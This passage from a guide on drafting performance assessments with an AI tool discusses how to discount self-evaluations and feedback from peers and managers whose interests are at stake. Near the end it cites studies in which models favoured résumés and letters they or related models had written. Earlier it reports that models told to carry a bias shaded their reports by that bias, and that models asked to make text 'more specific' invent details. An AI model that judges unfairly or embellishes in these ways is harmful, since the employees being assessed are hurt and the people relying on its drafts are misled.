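The same reward lowers belief in Q. by nine points at λ = 0.5 but by only two at λ = 0.9. A purely selfish author's recommendation gets no weight, because it does not depend on whether R. is any good. So the discount depends on more than the size of the stake, and a reader who knows that Q. has criticized friends before should discount Q.'s praise less.

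Oktar and colleagues tested the idea on 77 people, using the credit-card questions that Wu and colleagues later adapted for models. Trust fell as the bonus grew, but fell less when the person recommending the card was closer to the listener. A larger follow-up, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), added the property and medical versions. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with the average answers of 626 people.

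A simpler rule, the speaker's goodwill minus the speaker's reward, did about as well as the formula, and each accounted for roughly 32% of the variation in individual answers. The follow-up therefore included another experiment, with 555 people, in which speaker and listener gained together. For example, the two would split the referral bonus, or a drug company would pay doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Larger rewards now raised trust. The formula allowed for this and again matched the average answers closely (0.96 in all three scenarios), while the simple rule's predictions went in the wrong direction.

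That result matters for M. If the senior post is in M.'s own team, M.'s bonus will be larger if the better candidate gets it, which is a reason to trust M.'s opinion about which candidate is better. If the post is elsewhere, the bonus is not a reason to trust that opinion. A table of stakes should therefore note whether an author gains from an *accurate* assessment or only from a favorable or unfavorable one.

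The formula leaves out what the speaker knows. The experiments measured how Americans in online studies judge imaginary speakers, so they do not establish that real colleagues choose their words the way the formula assumes.

### Why biased praise can still be informative

Much of a personnel file is what economists call *cheap talk*, meaning statements that the author can make freely and the reader can't check. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that even a biased author can convey something this way, but only roughly.

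Suppose Q. knows what R. deserves on a scale from 0 to 100 and wants readers to settle on a score 10 points higher. If they took Q.'s number at face value, Q. would add 10. If they learned to subtract 10, Q. would add 20, so they can't trust any exact number from Q.

Now suppose Q. says only "weak" or "good", and the readers take "weak" to mean 0 to 30 and "good" to mean 30 to 100. If all scores are equally likely, their best guesses are the midpoints, 15 and 65. When R. deserves 20, Q. wants them to guess 30. "Weak" leads them to guess 15, which is 15 points off, while "good" leads them to guess 65, which is 35 off, so Q. does better by truthfully saying "weak". The boundary is at 30 because when R. deserves 30, Q. wants them to guess 40, which is 25 points from either guess.

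"Good" covers a range more than twice as wide as "weak", so criticism from a friend is more precise than praise. The number of usable categories shrinks quickly as the bias grows. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Truthful AI Advisors* that biases of 1, 4, 8 and 12 points on this scale allow at most 7, 4, 3 and 2 categories. At 25 points or more, only one category is left, so readers learn nothing from Q.'s opinion.

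In laboratory experiments that Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite, people revealed less as their interests diverged from the reader's, but often more than the theory predicts. Language models in the author's role revealed even more. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told eight models the true value and the size of their bias, and the models mostly reported the sum of the two. At the smallest bias, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.2 points of that sum on the 100-point scale. A reader who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true value. In a personnel file, nobody knows the bias, although the section on self-evaluations gives some averages.

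A drafting model should keep the broad category an interested author assigns and ignore finer distinctions within it. The draft should be the same whether Q. wrote "excellent" or "outstanding".

Some people want the same outcome whatever the truth is. R., for example, wants the post whether or not R. deserves it. In the simplest version of the theory, a bare "I am ready for this role" from such a person carries no information, as Wolitzky notes. Comparisons can still be informative. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that an expert who always wants the same result can credibly say which of several things is better, because exaggerating one comes at the expense of another.

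Wolitzky illustrates this with a seller who has two products and a buyer who will take at most one. If the seller just praises both, the buyer learns nothing and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which is better, the probability rises to 2/3, and both sides are better off. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) found that a ranking is more informative about each item when the list is longer, much as a student's class rank is highly informative about ability.

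An employer could use this by asking Q. to rank R.'s skills instead of asking how good R. is. "Better with customers than at planning" is harder to inflate than "great at both". But this works only if Q. has no reason to prefer one order over another. If Q. knows that the senior post is mostly planning, Q. will put planning first, and the ranking will be little more reliable than the praise.

The theory of cheap talk implies a heavier discount than the ratio of 3 for P. because it assumes that people feel no reluctance to lie and run no risk by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and fully checkable statements as two extremes of a continuum, and most statements in a file fall between them. R. took a risk in claiming to have cut resolution time by 30%, because the claim can be checked against the ticket log.

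Cheap talk also has an outcome that Wolitzky's notes call "babbling," in which authors write anything and readers ignore it. Neither side has a reason to change, since careful writing has no effect on a reader who ignores it. An employer that threw out all feedback from interested parties could create this outcome, and would lose whatever those parties were willing to report honestly.

### What an author leaves out

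An author with a stake can mislead without lying by choosing which facts to report. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

Milgrom studied how a careful buyer should respond to a salesman who may hide any fact about a product but can't misstate one. The salesman with the best product reveals everything. Buyers then know that a silent salesman doesn't have the best product, so they expect less from him. That gives the salesman with the next-best product a reason to speak up, and the same reasoning applies to each lower quality until only the salesman with the worst product might stay silent. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism," and the salesman's best response to it is to disclose everything.

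The same reasoning works in odds. Suppose the self-evaluation form asks for R.'s customer-satisfaction score and R. leaves that line blank. R. might do so with probability 0.1 if the score is good and 0.7 if it is bad. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or 1/7, so the odds that the score is good fall from 1:1 to 1:7, and the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

This assumes that R. had a chance to answer. If nobody asked for the score, R. would probably have said nothing whether it was good or bad, so the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 0.5. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that nobody asked, and that R. would certainly have been silent in that case, the probability of silence becomes 0.55 for a good score and 0.85 for a bad one. Belief then falls only to 0.39.

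*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) shows that this kind of doubt undermines Milgrom's result in general. If investors can't tell whether a company's manager has any news, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with none, so full disclosure never happens. Milgrom points out that his result needs a reader who can detect concealment.

A drafting model often sees the answers on a form without the questions, so it can't tell whether someone declined to answer or was never asked. The builder should include the questions in the file. When a missing fact is easy to look up, the model should ask for it instead of inferring anything from its absence. The support system probably stores R.'s satisfaction score, which is much better evidence than R.'s silence about it.

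When no one can look a fact up, human readers tend not to be suspicious enough of its omission. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the unfavorable, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. A short list of unanswered questions next to the draft would at least draw a manager's attention to the gaps.

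Limited space also forces writers to be selective. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least impressive fact reported. If a form has room for three achievements and R.'s third is organizing the holiday rota, R. probably had no fourth achievement of any importance.

Weak praise can count against the person praised. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) predicts that weak evidence backfires only when the listener expects the speaker to be persuading and to offer the strongest evidence available. It reports that this account fitted people's judgments in an experiment better than the alternatives. Suppose Q., a friend who wants R. to get the post, writes only that R. is punctual. Q. might have written that with probability 0.05 if R. were a strong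 leader and 0.2 if not. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so the probability that R. is a strong leader falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

The effect can also help R. If P. knows R.'s work well and the worst fault P. can name is a few late handovers, R. probably has no serious fault that P. knows of. But if Q. or P. has barely worked with R., a thin statement may only mean that that person had little to report.

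### Are the numbers just guesses?

Nobody knows that the probability of P. inventing or inflating a complaint is 0.3, so a critic could fairly say that the arithmetic makes a guess look precise.

The conclusion often holds across a wide range of guesses, though. If the probability were anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, P.'s ratio would be between 4.5 and 1.8, and belief between 0.82 and 0.64. Throughout that range, the claim is more likely true than false and still needs checking before a draft states it as fact. Anyone who decides how firmly to word P.'s claim is making a similar guess anyway, and a written number is easier for others to challenge.

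The objection is stronger when there are many statements, because errors multiply. If a reader sets each of five ratios 50% too high, the final odds are about 7.6 times too high, which turns an even chance into 0.88. A model should therefore not calculate a total score for R. this way or print probabilities in the draft. It can use rough ratios to decide which claims to check first and which need the author's name attached.

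### Does discounting attack the author?

Saying "P. only says that because P. wants the job" does not rebut P.'s claim about handovers. If the model discounts the claim because of P.'s motive, it may seem to be making the same mistake.

The discount applies only to what the model must take on P.'s word. The email P. attached about the missed handover in March would be equally good evidence if Q. had attached it, though P. may have left out emails about handovers that went well. If P. argues from figures in the ticket log, the model can check the argument without trusting P.

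A motive to criticize also moves the likelihood ratio toward 1, but can't by itself move it below 1. For that, P. would have to be more likely to complain about R.'s handovers when they were good than when they were bad, and rivalry gives no reason to expect that. The rivalry therefore justifies giving P.'s criticism less weight, but not treating it as evidence that the handovers were fine.

Discounting too heavily is still a real danger. Oktar and colleagues warn that when people see a speaker as entirely self-interested, they may dismiss everything the speaker says, and middle ground becomes hard to find. They suggest this helps keep political opponents apart, since each side believes the other's sources are selfish. At work, R.'s supporters could likewise dismiss every critic as jealous.

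One safeguard is to set the discount from the table of stakes before reading the statement, and to treat comparable stakes alike. If P.'s rivalry raises the probability of a false claim to 0.3, Q.'s friendship and need for a reference should raise it about as much, unless there is evidence that Q. is more scrupulous. Otherwise the model or its user can discount whichever statements are inconvenient.

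R.'s denial of S.'s complaint needs the same care. Oktar and colleagues point out that a defendant benefits from an acquittal whether guilty or not. R. might deny shouting with probability 0.98 if innocent and 0.85 if guilty, which makes the denial only 1.15 times as likely if R. is innocent. The denial is therefore weak evidence of innocence, but it shouldn't count against R. either, because an innocent person would have written it too.

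## Self-evaluations

An employee who writes a self-evaluation has more to gain from the assessment than anyone else, and is also the only witness to some of the work. Researchers usually judge self-evaluations by comparing employees' ratings of themselves with their supervisors' ratings of them.

### How far employees and supervisors disagree

*Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) combined the results of 128 samples of employees. The correlation between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings was 0.22 across the 115 samples that measured it, which covered 37,752 people. This means that one rating accounts for about 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in the other. Part of the disagreement is noise, since the same person might give a different rating a week later. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation to 0.34 and the share to about 12%.

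They also measured *leniency*, which is how much higher one group's average rating is than another's for the same people. In Western samples, employees rated themselves 0.32 standard deviations higher than their supervisors did. (The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average.) If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average self-rating sits at about the 63rd percentile of supervisors' ratings, which is a modest inflation. Leniency also depended on the setting and on the rating scale's format and content. *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* found no leniency under conditions chosen to favor accurate self-ratings.

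Suppose R. gives a self-rating 1.5 standard deviations above the supervisors' average, and the two kinds of rating are equally spread out. Since the average self-rating is already 0.32 above the supervisors' average, R. is 1.18 above the average self-rating. The best prediction of the supervisor's rating is then

0.22 × (1.5 − 0.32) = 0.26

standard deviations above the supervisors' average. Leniency explains little of that drop, because subtracting 0.32 from 1.5 still leaves 1.18. The weak correlation does the rest. If everyone stopped inflating their self-ratings tomorrow, employees and supervisors would still disagree about who is good. The prediction is also very loose: supervisors' ratings spread around it almost as widely (98%) as they spread around their own average.

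The result predicts how a supervisor would rate R., which may differ from how well R. works. Suppose each rating reflects true performance plus errors unrelated to the errors in the other. The correlation between the two ratings is then the product of their correlations with true performance. A correlation of 0.22 would result if supervisors' ratings correlated at 0.55 with true performance and self-ratings at 0.40, or if those two figures were swapped. A gap of 0.32 could mean that employees rate themselves too generously or that supervisors rate them too harshly. (The section on feedback from peers and managers covers how reliable supervisors are.) Many supervisors also read the self-evaluation before giving their own rating, which can bring the two ratings closer together without making either more accurate.

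*Too good to be true?* (Cho, Berry and colleagues, 2023) combined studies that asked employees how their supervisor would rate them. It concluded that the answers are generally no substitute for the supervisor's actual rating, especially in collectivistic cultures.

### What each of them misses

Low agreement would be less of a problem if one side knew more than the other. In *Blind Spots in Assessing and Predicting Key Dimensions of Job Performance*, Schroder, Ingold and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to separate what supervisors' ratings and self-ratings share from what is unique to each. According to a University of Zurich summary, the average overlap was 13%, close to Heidemeier and Moser's corrected figure. The overlap was even smaller for behavior such as helping a colleague with a problem, which a supervisor may never see.

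Each unique part was related to something employers care about. Employees' own view of their performance had more to do with how conscientious they were, and the supervisors' view had more to do with the employees' mental ability. Schroder and colleagues conclude that both perspectives can add information. But people who think of themselves as conscientious may simply describe their work more favorably, in which case part of the relationship reflects self-image. The finding is therefore a good reason to read self-evaluations, but only weak evidence that they are accurate.

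### Why the same discount is unfair

People inflate their self-evaluations by different amounts, so a model can't compare employees fairly by subtracting the same amount from each. In *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, Exley and Kessler (2022) gave American online workers a 20-question math and science test, then asked how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, with the statement "I performed well on the test." The participants knew that an employer might see the answer and use it to set their pay. Women's answers were 13 points lower than those of men with the same score.

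Part of the gap came from what people believed about their own scores. Across the study's versions of this test, women averaged 9.9 correct answers and men 9.3, but women thought they had 8.8 right and men thought they had 11.1. After participants learned their exact score and how it compared with other people's, the gap fell to 7 points. A gap also remained when participants knew that the employer might see their real score.

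Men rated themselves higher than women even when no employer would see the answers, so they were not simply boasting to get paid. Without an employer, both men and women lowered their ratings by almost the same amount, and the gap stayed as large. It disappeared when people rated someone else's performance, and when the test was about verbal skills. The employers in the experiment paid more to people who rated themselves higher, so the gap lowered women's pay.

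Suppose a man rates himself at 60 and an equally good woman rates herself at 47. Subtracting 10 points from each leaves the full 13-point gap. Multiplying both by 0.22 shrinks the gap to about 3 points, but shrinks any real difference between a good employee and a poor one by the same factor. Adding 13 points to every woman's rating would overcorrect for women who already rate themselves highly, and would treat employees differently because of their sex. The result on verbal skills also shows that the right correction depends on the task.

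There is less evidence on culture. Equality Action Center's *Identifying Bias in Performance Evaluations* (2025), a guide for employers, warns that strong modesty norms can make women, people of Asian descent and first-generation professionals uncomfortable with self-promotion. But in a survey by Kickresume, which makes résumé software, 20% of respondents in Asia gave their own performance an A+, compared with 12% in Europe and 11% in the US. Kickresume surveyed only its own users, so this is weak evidence about Asian employees in general, but it is still a reason not to infer someone's modesty from where they live.

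Individuals also differ within any group. In the same survey, 29% said they describe themselves exactly as they are, 38% said they make themselves look a little better, 8% said they play down their abilities and 3% said they exaggerate their achievements. If those answers are roughly honest, a standard discount would be unfair to the more than a third of employees who don't inflate their self-evaluations.

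### Exclude, discount or split

An employer can withhold self-evaluations from the drafting model, as Personio does. The best evidence on this comes from a software fault that stopped managers at a multinational financial company from seeing employees' self-ratings before giving their own in 2016. *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?* (Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal, 2025) compares that year with 2015, 2017 and 2018.

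Without seeing employees' self-ratings, managers gave lower ratings on average, and their ratings followed the self-ratings less closely. Managers had evidently been anchoring on the self-ratings, letting them pull their own judgments closer. But the gaps between men and women and between white employees and employees of color barely changed, apparently because managers anchored on the previous year's ratings instead.

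Among new employees, who had no previous ratings, women of color were rated the same as white women and men, although they usually gave themselves the lowest self-ratings. Men of color lost the benefit of their usually higher self-ratings, according to a summary by the Harvard Kennedy School. Bohnet and colleagues call the evidence on new employees suggestive, and they had no objective measure of performance, so they could not tell whether the ratings became more accurate.

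The company later stopped showing self-evaluations to managers. A drafting tool that excludes self-evaluations can still be influenced by them indirectly. Personio's tool, for example, reads past manager reviews, which a manager may have written with the employee's self-review at hand. Excluding self-evaluations also loses any information that only the employee had. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025), Bohnet suggests a compromise in which employees still write self-evaluations but managers discuss them only after making up their own minds. A drafting tool could similarly write from the other documents first and read the self-evaluation afterward.

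Discounting the whole document keeps the employee's account in the file, but it treats a verifiable figure the same way as a boast. It also doesn't correct for differences in how much employees promote themselves. An instruction to "give self-evaluations less weight" is also hard to apply to prose. A model might add "reportedly" to everything or drop the least fluent sentences.

The third policy is to split the self-evaluation into separate statements and treat each according to its kind:

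| Kind of statement | Example from R. | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Resolution time fell by 30% | Look it up and use the figure in the record |
| Claim of credit | R. caused the fall | Look for dates, comparisons and witnesses; otherwise present it as R.'s view |
| Self-praise | "I am ready for this role" | Leave it out, for every employee |

This is probably the best of the three, because it uses what the employee knows while removing most of the room for self-promotion. In Exley and Kessler's experiment, a man and a woman who each had 10 correct answers rated their performance differently, but a record of the test would show 10 for both. The figure has to come from the record, though, because most women underestimated their scores and most men overestimated theirs. Heidemeier and Moser provide some indirect support, finding that the use of "nonjudgmental"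 performance indicators was one of the main influences on how closely employees and supervisors agreed. None of these studies tested the split itself.

Under this policy, a modest employee may still leave out achievements as well as adjectives, and a model can't check a fact that nobody mentions. It would help to ask every employee the same factual questions and to give them a list of their projects from the company's systems to correct and complete. When the Harvard Gazette (2020) asked Exley about dropping self-evaluations from hiring, she likewise preferred changing the system to changing how women behave, but said that researchers still had to find out which changes work in which settings.

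The other weakness is that the split favors work that leaves a record, such as closing tickets, over work that usually doesn't, such as calming down an upset colleague, which is the kind of behavior supervisors and employees agree on least. If R. reports having trained two new team members, the model should ask for their names so that somebody can check with them. If nobody can confirm the claim, the draft can still include it as R.'s account, since leaving it out would teach employees to do only work that the software records.

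### R.'s claim to have cut resolution time by 30%

"I cut resolution time by 30%" claims both that resolution time fell by 30% and that the writer caused the drop. The AI can check most of the first claim against the ticket log. Resolution time fell from 10.0 to 8.2 hours, or 18%, so the draft should use 18%.

Before treating the difference as an exaggeration, the model should ask how R. arrived at 30%. If 8.2 hours is the average for the last quarter and the figure for December alone was 7.0, both numbers are correct and R. chose the better one. R. may also have left out tickets that were waiting for a customer's reply. If R. has no explanation, the error is a reason to check R.'s other figures more carefully, but it could still be an honest mistake.

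To test R.'s claim of credit, the model could ask what R. changed and when. If R. introduced a new way of sorting tickets in March but the times began to fall in January, the new system did not start the improvement. A comparison with other teams would help more. If similar teams' times fell by 15% over the same period, R.'s team would have reached 8.5 hours by keeping pace, which leaves only 0.3 hours for anything R. did differently. If other teams' times stayed flat, R.'s claim becomes much more plausible, though a new product with fewer faults could also have shortened the team's times.

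The self-evaluations of R.'s team members might help too. If three people each claim to have designed the new sorting system, at least two of them are probably overstating their part. But a tool should not read one employee's self-evaluation to assess another employee unless the employer has told staff that the tool does this.

If none of this is available, the draft could read: "The team's average resolution time fell by 18%, from 10.0 to 8.2 hours. R. credits a new ticket-sorting system; the file contains no other evidence about the cause." This is less impressive than R.'s version, but the people filling the senior post can rely on it.

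### Self-evaluations written with AI

*Managers, employees turn to ChatGPT to write performance reviews* (Axios, February 2024) quoted an employee who used ChatGPT for self-reviews, especially when the manager was busy and far from the daily work. Using AI to help with reviews has since become common. In a survey of about 300 marketers for HubSpot's *Performance Review Playbook (+ AI Toolkit)*, 35% had used AI in their review process, and the same share said they paste in a draft and ask AI to make it stronger or more specific. Asking for more specific text is risky because a model without further facts can only invent some or embellish those it has.

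A well-written self-evaluation used to show at least that its author could write well and had taken some trouble over it. There is little research on whether this is still true of self-evaluations, but several studies have looked at job applications. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied 5.8 million applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some workers a tool that wrote a cover letter for each job. Afterward, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%.

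The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters AI had written, so people who wrote good letters themselves lost some of the benefit. The tool helped weak writers most, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on. Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, which summarize their past jobs on the site and are harder to fake. The correlation between those scores and being contacted rose by 22%.

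Employers had good reason to change. The Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that Galdin and Silbert studied the same site and found that, after the tool arrived, a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In other experiments, Cowgill and colleagues found a smaller loss, with AI reducing evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%, according to Columbia Business School. The three studies measured different things, so their figures don't conflict.

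When AI helps write a self-evaluation, some parts lose more of their value than others. *Labor market signals (2026)* describes two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without getting them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standardized passages that had little influence on recruiters. The equivalent in a self-evaluation would be a paragraph about being a proactive team player, which had little value even before AI.

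A manager who has worked with R. for three years can assess R. almost as well once R.'s prose stops being informative. A drafting model has never met R., so it is in much the same position as an employer on Freelancer.com. It should give no credit for polish and rely on records of past work, as those employers learned to do.

Models may have trouble ignoring polished writing, especially their own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that GPT-4o and other models of that period preferred résumés they had written themselves to human-written ones of similar quality. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who submitted human-written résumés. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or having it vote together with smaller models, reduced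 the preference by 17% to 63%.

A test on newer models suggests that giving evaluators facts also helps. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of them score the letters from 1 to 10. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favored writer, scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Even with the CV, in the worst combination of models, about two of 25 stronger candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which model had written their letter.

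Performance reviews could produce the same unfairness. If an employer's writing assistant and its drafting tool run on the same model, an employee who uses the assistant may come out ahead of an equally good colleague who writes unaided. Splitting the self-evaluation into short, plain statements before the model judges anything should remove much of the style that the model might favor. (The section on persuasive wording covers models' preference for confident answers.)

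The model shouldn't guess whether AI wrote a self-evaluation. Cui and colleagues describe current detection tools as unreliable, and a wrong guess could hurt someone who simply writes well.

### Credit for work done with AI

AI also makes it harder to tell who did the work that a self-evaluation describes. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports that 63% of 200 directors and senior managers surveyed in Singapore said it had become harder to gauge an employee's original contribution. The work platform monday.com commissioned the survey and sells software for tracking work, so it benefits from the finding. Of the managers who had changed how they evaluate staff, 75% said they now reward how often someone uses AI, compared with 63% who said they give more weight to critical thinking.

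This gives employees a reason to advertise their use of AI, but they also have reasons to hide it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in four experiments that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do. In the 13 studies in *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), participants paid workers less if the workers had used AI. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) reports that 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code and rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

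Fear of a penalty can make people's work worse. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations. They followed the recommendations less often when the person evaluating them could see whether they did, and performed worse as a result.

An employee's statement about using AI is interested testimony, and its likely bias depends on what the employer rewards. "I did this without AI" may be a boast at one company and an admission at another. A model that marked down everyone who disclosed using AI would favor those who used it and kept quiet, so it should either ask every employee the same question about AI use or leave the subject out of the assessment.

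A better question is what the employee contributed. Chris Jordan, a regional vice-president at monday.com, suggests looking at who framed the problem, who challenged the AI's output and who made the final decision. Suppose R.'s team began using an AI assistant to answer simple tickets in the spring. R. deserves much of the credit for faster resolution if R. proposed the assistant, tested it and caught its wrong answers about refunds, but little if head office installed it for every team. The assistant might also explain the 30%, if R. counted the tickets the assistant closed by itself and the log's average leaves them out.

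## Feedback from peers and managers

Colleagues and managers have less reason than the employee to make the employee look good, but their own interests can still push an assessment up or down.

### What peers and managers stand to gain

A colleague who wants the same promotion gains from a bad assessment, and a friend may feel obliged to help produce a good one. Colleagues who review each other every year can also trade favors, since both do better by being generous. Some scientists have cheated this way when journals let them suggest reviewers for their own papers, naming accomplices or even themselves under secret accounts, according to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*.

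Fear, like friendship, can lead people to leave out criticism. Someone who will soon need the employee's approval may do this, especially if the employee is their boss. If nobody else on R.'s team complains about R., that is only weak evidence that R. leads the team well.

A manager's bonus may depend on the team's figures. If the manager hired or promoted the employee, a bad review would reflect badly on that decision. Some managers want to keep a good employee, and others want to pass a poor one on to another team. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, cite research on further motives. Managers sometimes raise ratings to reward people they like or to encourage loyalty, and lower them to punish employees who work well but are rebellious. They may also want to avoid a quarrel with someone they see every day.

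The employer's systems often record who hired an employee and which of their reviewers the employee also rates, and the tool's builder can add both to the table of stakes.

### How far raters agree

*Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings* (Conway and Huffcutt, 1997) combined earlier studies to measure how closely people agree when they rate the same employees. In the table below, *reliability* is the correlation between two raters of the same kind, such as two supervisors.

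| Rater | Reliability of one rater | Correlation with a supervisor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.50 | – |
| Peer | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Subordinate | 0.30 | 0.22 |

A reliability of 0.50 means about half the variation in supervisors' ratings comes from things two supervisors would see alike, and the other half depends on which supervisor did the rating. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found almost the same figure, 0.52. Conway and Huffcutt also found that agreement tended to be higher for simpler and nonmanagerial jobs, so a team leader like R. is probably harder to rate than most employees.

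Some of the disagreement may be useful, because one manager may see an employee with customers while another sees the same employee only in planning meetings. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* finds that counting even a moderate part of the differences between raters as information rather than error brings the reliability of supervisors' ratings closer to accepted standards.

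Peers and supervisors seem to disagree mainly because each single rating is noisy. Dividing their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates how well they would agree if there were enough raters of each kind to average out the noise:

0.34 ÷ √(0.50 × 0.37) = 0.79

The same calculation for supervisors and subordinates gives 0.57, so subordinates seem to judge an employee partly by different things than supervisors do, which is a good reason to ask them. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* also supports collecting ratings from people at different levels of an organization.

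Raters are less informative about separate skills. According to *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, the reliable part of ratings from several sources comes mainly from overall performance and the kind of rater. A draft should therefore give little weight to a manager scoring R. slightly higher on planning than on communication.

### Work and self-presentation

High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two supervisors can agree when the same act has misled them both. Psychologists use the term *self-monitoring* for adjusting one's behavior to suit the people present. *Self‐monitoring and job performance*, by Moser, Ebner and colleagues, combined 35 samples and found a correlation of 0.12 between self-monitoring and job performance. The correlation appeared in supervisors' ratings but not in measures of outcomes. It also appeared in ratings of *contextual*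 performance, which includes helping colleagues, but not in ratings of the job's core tasks.

Moser and colleagues conclude that the relationship is more about style than substance. If so, part of a manager's review may be the employee's self-presentation, which the manager believes and repeats. That part is probably small, since a correlation of 0.12 accounts for only 1.4% of the variation in performance, and the results varied considerably between samples. People who are good at reading social situations may also be more helpful colleagues, which sales figures would not measure.

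Subordinates may be harder to impress. *Do chameleons lead better* (Lei, Wang and Pinto, 2023) combined 55 samples covering 9,029 people and found that high self-monitors scored as more effective leaders. But when subordinates did the rating, self-monitoring typically had no significant relationship with effectiveness. The only person in R.'s file who may report to R. is S., who has a grievance, so the file needs comments from others on the team.

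A drafting model can't measure how much R. changes their behavior to impress M., and it shouldn't try. But it can ask M. how they know each claim in the review. "R. is excellent with angry customers" is M.'s own observation if M. listened to the calls. If M. got it from R.'s weekly updates, it is R.'s testimony, and the draft should attribute it to R.

### When pay or promotion depends on the rating

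Jawahar and Williams combined 22 experiments, with 57,775 participants, that compared ratings for decisions such as pay and promotion with ratings for research or employee development. Ratings were 0.32 standard deviations higher when a decision depended on them. The effect was larger in conditions closer to real performance reviews:

| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real workplaces: 0.41 | Laboratories: 0.09 |
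| Raters | Members of organizations: 0.50 | Students: 0.22 |
| Direction | Rating a subordinate: 0.40 | Rating a superior: 0.09 |

Each of these comparisons rests on a fairly small number of studies, and in a few studies the effect ran the other way.

Inflated ratings do harm when one manager inflates and another doesn't. R. could then gain a third of a standard deviation over an equally good candidate just by having the more lenient manager. If every manager inflated ratings by the same amount, the order of the candidates would stay the same.

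Jawahar and Williams warn that collecting ratings "for research purposes" and then using them for decisions is "a one-time solution at best" and dishonest at worst. The same applies to feedback that colleagues gave for development, even though it may seem sensible to rely on it because less depended on it. Once colleagues learn that a candid remark kept someone from getting a raise, they will make fewer such remarks. Tools that pull in comments from throughout the year may use development feedback without anyone having decided that they should, so the builder should label each comment with the purpose its author was told, and leave out any that the employer promised not to use for pay or promotion.

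Jawahar and Williams suggest giving feedback more often and holding managers accountable for their ratings, but they found little research on how to make either work with real managers.

### When rivals rate each other

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) describes an experiment in which 144 people drew pictures, submitted them to exhibitions and scored other people's pictures from 0 to 10. In the competitive version, artists whose pictures were accepted shared the reward. The Conversation reports that some reviewers deliberately marked down pictures competing with their own. Reviewers in this version also agreed less with one another, and exhibitions rejected more good pictures, as judged by 620 outside evaluators.

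*Catch Me if I Can* (2020) points out that a reviewer in this game who cared only about winning would give every picture the lowest score. Asking reviewers to rank the pictures instead prevents this, because the best way to cheat then depends on how the reviewer's own work compares with the rest.

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) measured how far rivals' assessments of one another departed from a neutral judge's. For half an hour, 160 students, in groups of eight, addressed letters and stuffed envelopes. The students then counted one another's envelopes and rated the quality from 0 to 1, as did a US Postal Service letter carrier who had no stake. Output in the table is the number of envelopes adjusted for quality.

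| Payment | Average output according to the letter carrier | Average output according to peers |
|---|---|---|
| About $1 per envelope, no prize | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| $25 prize, peers have no say | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| $25 prize, peers help decide who wins | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When students could influence who won, they under-reported their rivals' output by about a fifth. They also seem to have marked rivals down when it earned them nothing, though this result was only marginally significant. Output fell in the last group, apparently because students expected unfair treatment. Only 60% of them thought their rivals would report their output correctly.

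The students distorted opinions more readily than counts. When they could influence the prize, they marked down the quality of a rival's work by about 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale, even if they and the rival had produced the same number of envelopes. They systematically undercounted only rivals who had produced more. A model should therefore be warier when P. calls R. "careless" than when P. says R. "left four handovers unfinished in March," because R. could check and refute the second claim.

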